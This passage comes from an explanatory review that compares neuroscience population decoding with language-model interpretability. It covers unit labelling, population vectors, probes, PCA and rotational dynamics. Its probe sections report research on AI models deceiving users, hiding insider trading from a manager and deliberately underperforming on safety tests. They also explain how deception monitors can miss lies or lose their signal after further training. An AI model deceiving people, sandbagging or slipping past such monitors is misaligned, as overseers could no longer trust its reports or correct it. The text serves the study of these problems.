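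How finely researchers divide concepts matters in practice for safety work. A unit for deception might respond both to a con man in a novel and to the model's own plan to mislead its user. Most people would call both deception, so an audit would record the unit as responding to a single concept. But an alarm based on that unit would give false alarms when users asked for detective stories.

### Weak activations

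Because loss is an average, a rise of 2.9% can hide severe damage to a few predictions. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the rise is 0.058. If the damage is spread evenly, the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 6%. But the loss would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the correct token became about 300 times less likely on the hundredth. Weak activations could therefore still be decisive in a small share of cases. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with averaging in Morcos's accuracy scores.

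The 92.2% covers only the experts chosen for each token, where the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units. They left untouched one other expert, which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted that shared expert as well and found that the procedure keeps about 18% of the active units instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the units together lowers that share to 12% for the same loss.

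inneratom-ai also repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding for each how many units it must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of units went up all the same, because the models grew faster than the share shrank.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
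|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that individual units are readable. But even if every unit had a correct label, an explanation of one token from the largest Gemma 3 model could contain 286,000 labels.

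Another doubt is that units in a mixture-of-experts model may look unusually selective partly because each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering of the same tokens, and the units looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this holds for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and inneratom-ai points out that this model's router depends much less on which token it is routing.

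All these measurements also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this objection to the Goodfire studies. It argues that interpretability was meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which ordinary text is the least likely to reveal. The post proposes tests on random gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, patterns a model must learn within the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are inputs written to defeat a model's safety training. Bolukbasi's result is a reason to take the objection seriously, because the BERT labels changed when the texts did. Until someone runs these tests, a description of a unit amounts to a detector whose error rates are known only for ordinary text.

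### Facts spread over many units

Some behaviours do depend on few units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for small groups of units, which it calls communities, without specifying their function in advance. A community is necessary if switching it off substantially changes the model's prediction, and sufficient if the prediction largely survives when everything else in the same MLP layers is off. In one case, six units, along with four that are always active, could replace the whole MLP computation of six layers. The median change in the prediction, measured by KL divergence, was 0.053, where 0 means no change. This is about the same as changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 34% and 66%. The paper also cites a group of 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carries out addition. For many prompts,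 the search found no such community. It may have missed them, or none may exist.

The gap between six units and 286,000 is due more to what each experiment tested than to the models. A grammar test measures only whether the model prefers "is" to "are", and a search for communities leaves the other layers running. Preserving every prediction across all layers at once takes the larger number. A claim that a behaviour "depends on 100 units" always depends on how the behaviour was scored and what the experimenter left switched on.

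Factual knowledge lies in between. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong. These units represent related things, which helps someone who wants to understand an answer. Certifying that a dangerous fact is gone is harder, since a few overlooked units might be enough to bring it back.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also provides direct evidence against relying on units. It compares them with principal components, the directions along which a population's activity varies most, in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The principal components accounted for the network's behaviour more fully than the units did, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could fairly reply that AlexNet predates the improvements that made Inception v1's units easier to read, but then readable units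 would depend on particular design choices, which a developer could reverse.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition belongs in the residual stream, which would be consistent with most MLP units being readable. The claim is about well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity, since a model with spare capacity can represent things without compressing them. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, which typically has several times fewer dimensions than a layer has MLP units, so the pressure to compress is much greater there. Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. She also cites a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into working parts. It finds fewer active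 parts in the MLPs than there are units, whereas one would expect more if the MLPs used superposition.

The argument rests on plausibility considerations, and only the last is a measurement. But it fits the other findings of 2026, and it places the difficulty in the connections between units rather than in the units themselves. How strongly one unit directly affects another depends on how closely the vector the first writes aligns with the direction the second reads. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 overlap by around 0.016. Each accidental overlap is tiny, but a late unit receives such contributions from hundreds of thousands of earlier units.

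*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines the same problem in a one-layer transformer. It defines an interference weight as a connection that links two interpretable parts through the narrow stream and is useless or harmful to what the model does. Some of these weights are large, and they can join parts that are never active together on real text. A researcher could therefore label every unit correctly and still draw a wrong diagram of how the units work together.

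## Decoding information from many neurons

Decoding aims to determine what a network as a whole registers at a given moment, which labelling units one by one doesn't reveal. Experimenters record the activity of many units under known conditions and look for a rule that turns the joint activity into an estimate of some variable, such as the direction of a movement or the truth of a statement. The rule can be accurate even if no single unit can be interpreted on its own. Neuroscientists have built such rules since the 1980s, and interpretability researchers use nearly the same mathematics.

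### The population vector

In the early 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues trained monkeys to reach from a central button to surrounding ones, and recorded cells in the motor cortex, which helps to control voluntary movement. Most of the cells had a preferred direction, and their firing fell off gradually as the movement turned away from it:

d(θ) = b + k · cos(θ − θ₀)

Here d is the firing rate, θ the direction of the movement, θ₀ the cell's preferred direction, b its baseline rate and k the amount by which direction raises or lowers that rate. In an experiment published in 1986, the three-dimensional version of this curve fitted 224 of 282 cells related to arm movement. As in V1, one cell's firing rate usually corresponds to more than one direction.

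Georgopoulos's solution was to add arrows. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, as long as its firing rate above baseline, and the sum is the population vector:

P = Σᵢ (dᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ

Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that points in cell i's preferred direction. A cell that fires below its baseline contributes an arrow pointing the opposite way.

Suppose four cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with b = 20 and k = 10 spikes a second, and the movement is at 30°.

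| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Above baseline | Arrow (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

The arrows add up to (17.3, 10.0), which points at exactly 30°, although no cell prefers that direction. This result depends on the even spacing. If the experimenter records a fifth cell that also prefers 0°, the sum becomes (26.0, 10.0) and the estimate drops to 21°.

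The experimenter must first work out each cell's preferred direction from movements in known directions. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* describes the usual procedure in two dimensions, which fits each cell's average firing rate to the sine and cosine of the target's angle. Adding the population vectors from successive moments then gives a predicted path for the hand.

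Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, proved that the method is exact if the tuning curves are symmetrical, the preferred directions are evenly spread, and b and k are unrelated to preferred direction. With 475 cells from two monkeys, the vector missed the true direction by 14.6° on average. In one example it pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the hand moved. When the researchers resampled the cells and their firing, 95% of the resulting vectors fell within about 11° of their own average, and this spread hardly shrank beyond 150 cells. Random variation therefore accounted for only part of the error, and more cells of the same kind would not have removed the rest. Average errors ranged from 10° to 35° across twelve rules for setting the arrows' lengths.

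The leech has a natural version of the four-cell example. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on four pressure-sensitive cells in a segment of its body. The cells have cosine-shaped tuning curves with peaks evenly spaced around the animal's circumference. Experimenters could locate a touch from the cells' spike counts with a typical error of about 11° (3% of the circle). The leech, which bends away from a touch, was off by about 29° (8%). The four cells therefore carry more than enough information for the reflex, though this doesn't show that the leech computes anything like a sum of arrows.

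### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface decodes neural activity as it happens and uses the result to control a device. Andrew Schwartz had worked on the population vector with Georgopoulos, and in 2008 he and his colleagues used a version of it to let monkeys feed themselves with a robotic arm. One monkey succeeded in 61% of its attempts over two days. Schwartz told Live Science (*Monkey's Brain Runs Robotic Arm*) that the algorithm was "not exactly what is going on in the brain", and that the monkey's neural signals shifted closer to the algorithm with practice. Good control is weak evidence about the brain's original code because the animal can learn, within limits, to adapt its neural signals to the decoder.

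Interfaces have improved much since then. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he intends, and a language model finds the most likely words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right.

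That score measures the neural decoder and the language model together, so it overstates how clearly the neurons alone identify each word. It also comes from a formal test. If errors were independent, 99.2% accuracy per word would make about 92% of his average-length sentences, of roughly 11 words, free of mistakes. In daily use he marked 53% of sentences as completely correct straight away, though most of that use predates the best decoder, he was often tired, and he had switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster but less accurate. The software also had to recalibrate itself continually because the recorded signals drift. These problems arose even though the user cooperated and corrected the decoder's mistakes, which a safety monitor can't count on.

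The same electrodes let him steer a cursor by imagining hand movements. Information about the hand can therefore be decoded from an area the surgeons chose for speech, but this doesn't show whether the area helps move the hand.

### The same vector from a muscle code

The population vector's accuracy seemed to show that the motor cortex encodes the direction of the hand and leaves the muscles to the spinal cord. In 2000 Emanuel Todorov of University College London showed that the evidence didn't require this. He built a model in which cortical cells do nothing but activate groups of muscles. The force of a muscle depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening as well as on its activation, so the cortex has to compensate for both. Todorov worked backwards from a movement to the cortical activity that would produce it. Leaving aside a correction for the geometry of the arm, the population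 vector comes out proportional to

external force + mass × acceleration + damping × velocity + stiffness × position

where "external force" is the force the hand exerts on outside objects. The cells in this model have no separate signal for direction. But in a straight reach from the centre, the hand's position and velocity both point at the target, so the population vector points there too. With Todorov's values for the human arm, and a smooth 10-centimetre reach lasting half a second, the damping term peaks at about 3.8 newtons and the acceleration term at about 2.3. The vector therefore looks much like a record of the hand's velocity.

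The two theories make different predictions for other movements. If the hand carries a heavy weight, the acceleration term grows, so the vector should flip and point backwards while the arm brakes. A pure direction code gives no reason to expect this reversal. Researchers had already seen such reversals in monkeys that moved while holding a pendulum, and the reversals became more common as the pendulum got heavier.

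Todorov also tested a statistical method earlier researchers had used to sort cells by the variable that best explained their firing. He simulated 290 cells without any separate direction signal, and the method classified 43% of them as direction cells, close to the 47% in real recordings. Georgopoulos and James Ashe replied that their result hardly changed when they dropped a step in the analysis that Todorov had criticised. Todorov answered that, because nobody knew the right answer for the real cells, this showed only that any bias was equally large with or without the step. Daniel Moran and Schwartz objected that his model of muscle was too crude, but he got similar results with a much more detailed one. The physiologist Stephen Scott pointed out that none of this disproves a direction code. It does show that the accuracy of the population vector in ordinary reaching was not evidence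 for one.

### Mixed selectivity

The population vector is a linear decoder, meaning it multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results. A linear decoder can recover some variables only if the population contains the right kind of cell.

Suppose an animal must press a lever when it gets either a light or a tone, but not when it gets both or neither, a condition called exclusive-or. Cell A fires (1) when the light is on and is silent (0) otherwise, and cell B does the same for the tone. A linear decoder outputs "press" when w₁A + w₂B exceeds a threshold t. With neither signal the sum is 0, so t can't be negative. For the decoder to output "press" for either signal alone, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Since t isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ then exceeds t too, so any weights that work for the single signals also make the decoder wrongly output "press" when both are on.

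Now add a cell M that fires only when the light and the tone come together.

| Light (A) | Tone (B) | Both (M) | A + B − 2M | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of one half, the decoder is always right. Without the new cell, the four situations are the corners of a square in state space, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The new cell lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat sheet can separate the pairs. A cell that fired in proportion to A + B would not help, because the decoder can already compute that sum. This is why the strict definition of mixed selectivity requires a response that differs from the sum.

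In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for the effects of such cells in recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and then, depending on the task, had to recognise the same sequence or reproduce it by looking at the objects in order. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of task and objects. Rigotti and colleagues then altered the data so that each neuron's average response was the same in both tasks, which left no neuron selective for the task in the usual sense. They could still decode the task from the whole population, and accuracy improved as they added neurons. The analysis kept the selective neurons and removed their selectivity, although Hu and colleagues describe it as excluding those neurons.

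For example, a neuron might fire five more spikes in the recall task when the first object is a flower, and five fewer when it is a car. Averaged over the two objects, the task makes no difference to its firing. But a decoder that can identify the object from other neurons can use this one to identify the task. So a researcher who tests units one at a time for a variable and finds nothing has not shown that the network lacks information about it.

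The same richness makes decoding less informative about which variables the monkey uses. The experiment had 24 combinations of task and objects. If the population's responses to them vary in as many independent ways as possible, a linear decoder can learn any of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways of sorting the combinations into two groups. Each is a decodable variable, but very few could have been useful to the monkey.

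### Linear probes

The usual decoder for a language model is the linear probe. Researchers collect inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and record the activation vector x at some layer for each. They then fit weights w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability.

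The difference-of-means variant needs no fitting. If μ₁ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ₀ the average for false ones, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the probe classifies a new statement by whether w · x is above or below the value halfway between the two averages.

These methods can give very different weights. Suppose one unit's activation is the property (0 or 1) plus some noise, and another's is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the property perfectly, so a fitted probe gives the noise unit a large negative weight, although that unit carries no information about the property by itself. The difference of means gives it a weight of zero. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned researchers who decode brain scans that the weights of an accurate decoder cannot be taken to show where the brain represents something. The same applies to the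 weights of a fitted probe.

Linear probes can also overfit easily. In a space of n dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels on almost any set of n + 1 examples. The residual stream of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, so a probe trained on 2,000 statements could classify all of them correctly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The probe's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when measured on new examples.

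### Probes for deception

The probes most relevant to safety are designed to detect deception. In an influential 2025 study, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The training material was simple and included answers the model gave about plain facts when told to be honest or dishonest. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading from a manager and deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

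In these tests, a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary chats, unrelated to deception, would trigger it. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The transfer from plain facts to insider trading is impressive because a probe that had only memorised its training material would have failed. But the 1% doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest conversation about lying, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

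Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy in models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% in versions trained to reason step by step. Accuracy combines misses with false alarms. If both kinds of error were equally common, a probe with 90% accuracy would flag one honest argument in ten, which is ten times the false-alarm rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed on ordinary chats.

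Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry the information by training a probe, deleting its direction from the activations, training another on what remained, and so on. They found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in the larger ones. These models therefore have no single "deception direction", and an intervention that removes the direction found by one probe leaves others that still distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones.

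Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what they are about. The lie detectors the team tested, including a probe, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially when no one can tell from the transcript alone whether the model lied. Looking inside the model would be most useful in those cases.

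### Probes compared with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also build a detector from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They either fit weights to the strengths of the features, rather than to the raw activations, or pick the one feature that best matches the label. Supporters hoped that features would be cleaner inputs than raw activations and so make better detectors, particularly when labelled examples are scarce or conditions change.

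Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this hope in early 2025 on more than 100 classification datasets. They made the task harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, or by changing the kind of text between training and testing. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features did best on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on types of prompt absent from their training, while probes built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar types. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

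AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published the same year, found that the difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. A later reply argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering (changing a model's behaviour), but this does not change the results on detection.

One reason for these results is that the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ differs from the true activation x, so a detector that uses only the features loses any information in the difference. A probe on x has access to all of that information, but it requires knowing in advance what to look for and having labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder may find a feature that nobody thought to label, but the 2025 comparisons mostly measured how well it finds concepts that people had already labelled.

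### Information that a network holds but does not use

The most common mistake in interpreting a decoder is to conclude that the network uses whatever information the decoder can read. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues devised a partial test of whether the human brain uses such information. They trained a separate classifier on scans of each of many small patches of the brain to tell whether a person was looking at something animate or inanimate. For each patch, they measured how far the activity for each picture lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain bases its decision on that patch, pictures further from the boundary should be easier to categorise, so people should respond to them faster. The distances predicted reaction times in only some of the areas where category was decodable, most strongly towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the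 brain. Even there the evidence is only a correlation, because activity in a patch could match reaction times if the patch receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere.

Researchers can test a model more directly by deleting the information and letting the model keep running. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with BERT, an early Google model. They repeatedly trained a probe and deleted its direction, as Boxo and colleagues later did for deception, until no linear probe could read a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. Because deleting enough directions of any kind will harm a model, they compared this damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on that property.

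This distinction matters for a monitor if the model will be trained further. As long as the model stays the same, an alarm is useful whether or not the model uses the signal that sets it off. But if the model's deception doesn't depend on the signal, further training can weaken or erase the signal and leave the deception intact. A signal that the deception depends on is much harder to lose in this way.

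### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe can also learn something that accompanies its label in the training data. In 2023 Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes did well on plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but failed when the researchers inserted "not". A probe that had learned to recognise words that commonly appear together would fail in this way, because "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves "Paris" and "France" in place. Todorov had made the same kind of argument about the motor cortex. Direction and muscle commands went together in every straight reach, so recordings of straight reaches couldn't show which one the cells encoded.

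The risk is serious for deception because researchers usually obtain their examples by instructing a model to lie. Suppose 95% of the deceptive transcripts in a training set involve keeping a secret, and only 5% of the honest ones do. A probe that detects only secrecy will be 95% accurate on similar transcripts. If only 30% of deceptive responses in real use involve a secret, the probe will catch 30% of the deceptive responses. Its false-alarm rate may not change, so an operator tracking false alarms would not notice the drop.

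A probe with measured misses and false alarms is therefore a detector, the second of the four grades of assurance. Successful transfer, as from plain facts to insider trading, is some evidence for the third grade, but detectors missed some kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, which is evidence against extending that grade to deception in general. Developers can run probes as monitors on working models with very little computation, and can estimate their false-alarm rates from ordinary traffic. The hit rate is harder to establish because it requires known cases of the behaviour. Developers have hardly any known cases of a model deceiving them on its own initiative and hiding the fact, and the 95 to 99% figure comes from scenarios that researchers wrote.

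## Low-dimensional pictures of population activity

A probe finds only the property that someone chose and labelled in advance. Researchers who don't yet know what to look for can study the shape of the activity by compressing the state space to two or three axes and plotting the path that the population's point follows. Plots like these persuaded many neuroscientists to adopt the population view, and interpretability researchers now make similar ones for language models. These plots need careful interpretation, because the compression can produce smooth curves and loops from data that contain neither.

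### Principal component analysis

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in state space along which activity varies most. Let x be the list of firing rates at one moment and x̄ its average over all moments and conditions. The covariance matrix

C = average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

has one row and one column per neuron, and each entry measures how far two neurons' rates rise and fall together. The principal components are the arrows v of length 1 that satisfy

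Cv = λv

where λ is the variance of the activity along v. Researchers keep the two or three arrows with the largest λ and plot v · (x − x̄) along each of them for every moment.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 25 and their covariance is 20. The first component is (0.71, 0.71), with a λ of 45, which means the neurons tend to rise together. The second is (0.71, −0.71), with a λ of 5. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, so plotting it alone loses little. In that plot, a moment when the neurons fire 6 and 4 spikes a second above their averages becomes the single number 7.1.

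Variance is a poor measure of importance, though. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' rates, and one rate rises by 5 while the other falls by 5, the population's point moves but the muscle's input stays the same. PCA could rank that direction first although it has no effect on the muscle. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a monkey's motor cortex uses nearly perpendicular sets of directions for preparing a reach and for making it, which may be how the animal plans a movement without starting it.

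### Rotations in the motor cortex

The most influential of these pictures comes from a 2012 study of reaching monkeys by Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues, which has nearly 1,500 citations according to The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Neural Rhythms Drive Reaching Movements* reports that the team had expected individual neurons to map the direction, distance and speed of the movement. Instead they proposed that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the present state of the population determines its next state.

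They averaged each neuron's firing over repeats of the same reach, subtracted the average over all reaches, and used PCA to reduce the population to six dimensions. Then they fitted

dx/dt = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M

where x is now the six-dimensional state. The second condition makes M skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j is minus the entry in row j and column i. In two dimensions this leaves

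dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

If ω is 1 and the state is (3, 4), its velocity is (−4, 3), at a right angle to the line from the origin. The velocity is at a right angle to this line in any number of dimensions, because x · Mx = x · Mᵀx = −x · Mx, which means x · Mx is zero. The point can't move towards or away from the origin, so it circles. In six dimensions, the motion consists of circles in three separate planes, each with its own speed.

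This fit returns rotations whatever the data look like, so the evidence for rotation is how well the fit predicts the real motion. A skew-symmetric M has 15 free entries, compared with 36 for an unconstrained M. If the skew-symmetric M still predicts dx/dt nearly as well, the motion is mostly rotation.

In Churchland's monkeys, the state rotated for about one cycle, in the same direction for every reach, even when the reaches themselves went in opposite directions. Muscle activity did not rotate in this way, and neither did the activity of simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity. The team proposed that preparation sets the starting point, the cortex's activity then evolves on its own, and the muscles receive a mixture of the resulting rhythms. They could describe muscle activity as a sum of two rhythms, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two waves of adjustable size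 and speed can approximate many short, smooth curves.

### Firing order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, reanalysed data shared by Churchland's team, covering 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by when each fired fastest and found roughly the same order in every reach. They then averaged the activity within the early, middle and late thirds, plotted the three averages against one another, and got curves much like Churchland's.

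Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 neurons that resembled motor cortex only in that they fired in sequence. Each neuron produced one bump of activity, of random height, a millisecond after the neuron before it. Churchland's method produced circles when the simulated wave started at different times in different conditions, but not when all the neurons peaked together. They concluded that the method offers "little, if any, insight on the underlying neuronal mechanisms".

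A row of traffic sensors would give a similar picture. Each registers a passing car slightly later than the one before, so their joint activity traces a loop, although no sensor affects any other. A firing order is compatible with rotation, since both describe the same pattern, but the reanalysis shows that the cause can't be inferred from the pattern alone. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2021) describes an artificial network that did produce its sequences internally. After training, connections from earlier-peaking units to later-peaking ones had become stronger than connections the other way.

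Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found such ordered activity in several datasets. They call it a travelling wave, though it travels along the sorted list of neurons, which need not be neighbours in the brain. A wave is enough to produce a loop in one condition, but whether all conditions rotate together depends mostly on how much the activity differs between conditions compared with how much it changes within each. They also found that flattening a path to two dimensions sometimes reversed its direction of rotation.

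### Oscillations that PCA creates

In 2023 Maxwell Shinn proved that PCA can find oscillations in data that have none. Firing rates change smoothly, so activity is more similar at nearby moments than at distant ones. If this similarity depends only on the time between two moments, the patterns over time that capture the most variance are approximately sine and cosine waves. The first covers about half a cycle, the next a full cycle, and so on. Plotting them against each other produces an arc or a loop. The usual check on held-out data does not rule out this artifact, because those data are smooth too.

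Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calculated in 2018 that when PCA is applied to a long random walk in a space of many dimensions, component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A smooth two-dimensional curve that explains three quarters of the variance can therefore come from steps taken in random directions.

Defenders of rotational dynamics developed controls for this kind of problem. Churchland's team had shuffled the neurons' responses between conditions to see whether the rotation disappeared. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* found that simulated neurons tuned to movement could also produce rotations, and that the original shuffles did not distinguish them from real neurons. It introduced a shuffle that preserves the correlations between neurons, and still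 favoured the dynamical model.

Shuffling can also destroy ordinary features of the data and so make the real recordings look special. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham replaced it with surrogate data, which are random numbers with the same covariances as the recordings across times, neurons and conditions, but otherwise as unstructured as possible. The motor cortex recordings rotated more than their surrogates did, so smoothness, correlated neurons and similar responses to similar reaches are probably not enough to explain the rotation. A consistent firing order could still explain it, because such an order ties particular neurons to particular times, and the surrogates match the covariances of neurons and of times separately.

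### Rotation through a feedback loop

The surrogate test also does not identify the source of a rotation. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to control a simulated two-joint arm. The networks received the arm's position, speed and muscle activity after a delay of 50 milliseconds, and had to bring the hand back whenever a load pushed it away. A purely rotational model accounted for 55% of the moment-to-moment change in the network's output layer, compared with a median of 27% for surrogates.

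Kalidindi and colleagues then trained networks without recurrent connections, which let activity circulate within a layer. The activity of these networks rotated too. The networks still formed a loop with the arm, since each command moved the limb and the limb's new position and speed came back as input. The rotational model explained 39% of the change in the joints' angles and speeds, but only 2% of the change in muscle activity.

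If feedback can drive rotation, activity in the brain areas that receive sensation from the limb should rotate too. Kalidindi and colleagues found rotations in both the motor and the somatosensory cortex of monkeys that held their arms steady against similar loads. This confirms a prediction about a region that the original theory had not covered. It doesn't show that the motor cortex lacks its own generator of rotations, because researchers can test that only by disturbing the activity.

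Rotation is not a general law of the motor cortex either. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports that it was weak or absent when monkeys shaped their hands to grasp objects. Kuzmina and colleagues note that, in other brain regions, researchers have used the need to keep track of time to explain both why activity did not rotate during reaching in a region that plans movements and why it did rotate in a region that responds to speech. Because this explanation fits either result, it did not predict which one would occur.

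### Choices that depend on context

In 2013, Valerio Mante and colleagues used population activity to test whether the brain blocks irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main colour or the main direction of motion. The team used regression on each neuron's firing to find axes for motion, colour and choice, then followed the path of the population's activity along these axes.

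Both kinds of information reached the recorded neurons in both contexts. The path bent along the colour axis even when the monkey had to ignore colour, but only the relevant evidence moved it far along the choice axis. The team then trained a recurrent network on the same task, without fitting it to the recordings, and the network's activity followed similar paths.

They could take the network apart. In each context it had a line of almost stable states, called a line attractor, and the position on this line stored the evidence so far. A pulse of input pushed the state off the line. As the state settled back, it had moved along the line by

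Δ = s · u

where u is the push from the input and s, the selection vector, depends on the context. Suppose motion pushes the state by (1, 0) and colour by (0, 1). If s is (1, 0) in the motion context, motion evidence moves the stored total by 1 and colour evidence leaves it unchanged. In the colour context s is (0, 1), and the effects swap.

Mante's network matched features of recordings it wasn't trained on, which is better evidence than a curve fitted to those recordings. Zhang and colleagues also found line attractors in networks trained on a version of the task with a delay between cue and dots. But networks can solve the task in other ways. Marino Pagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that different rats trained on a similar task appeared to use different mixtures of mechanisms. Mante's network is therefore a model of one way a brain could solve the task.

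### One variable behind varied neurons

Neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, respond in many different ways while a monkey makes up its mind. Some ramp up, some ramp down, and many do neither. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, tested whether all of them could reflect one hidden variable. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and touched a target to answer. The model for the hidden variable x was

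dx/dt = −D · dΦ/dx + √(2D) · noise

The variable x moves like a ball rolling over a landscape Φ while random noise of strength D pushes it around. The trial ends when x reaches the edge for either choice. Each neuron i fires at a rate fᵢ(x), so it has a tuning curve for x, just as a visual cell has one for the angle of a bar. Genkin and colleagues inferred the landscape and the tuning curves together from the spikes.

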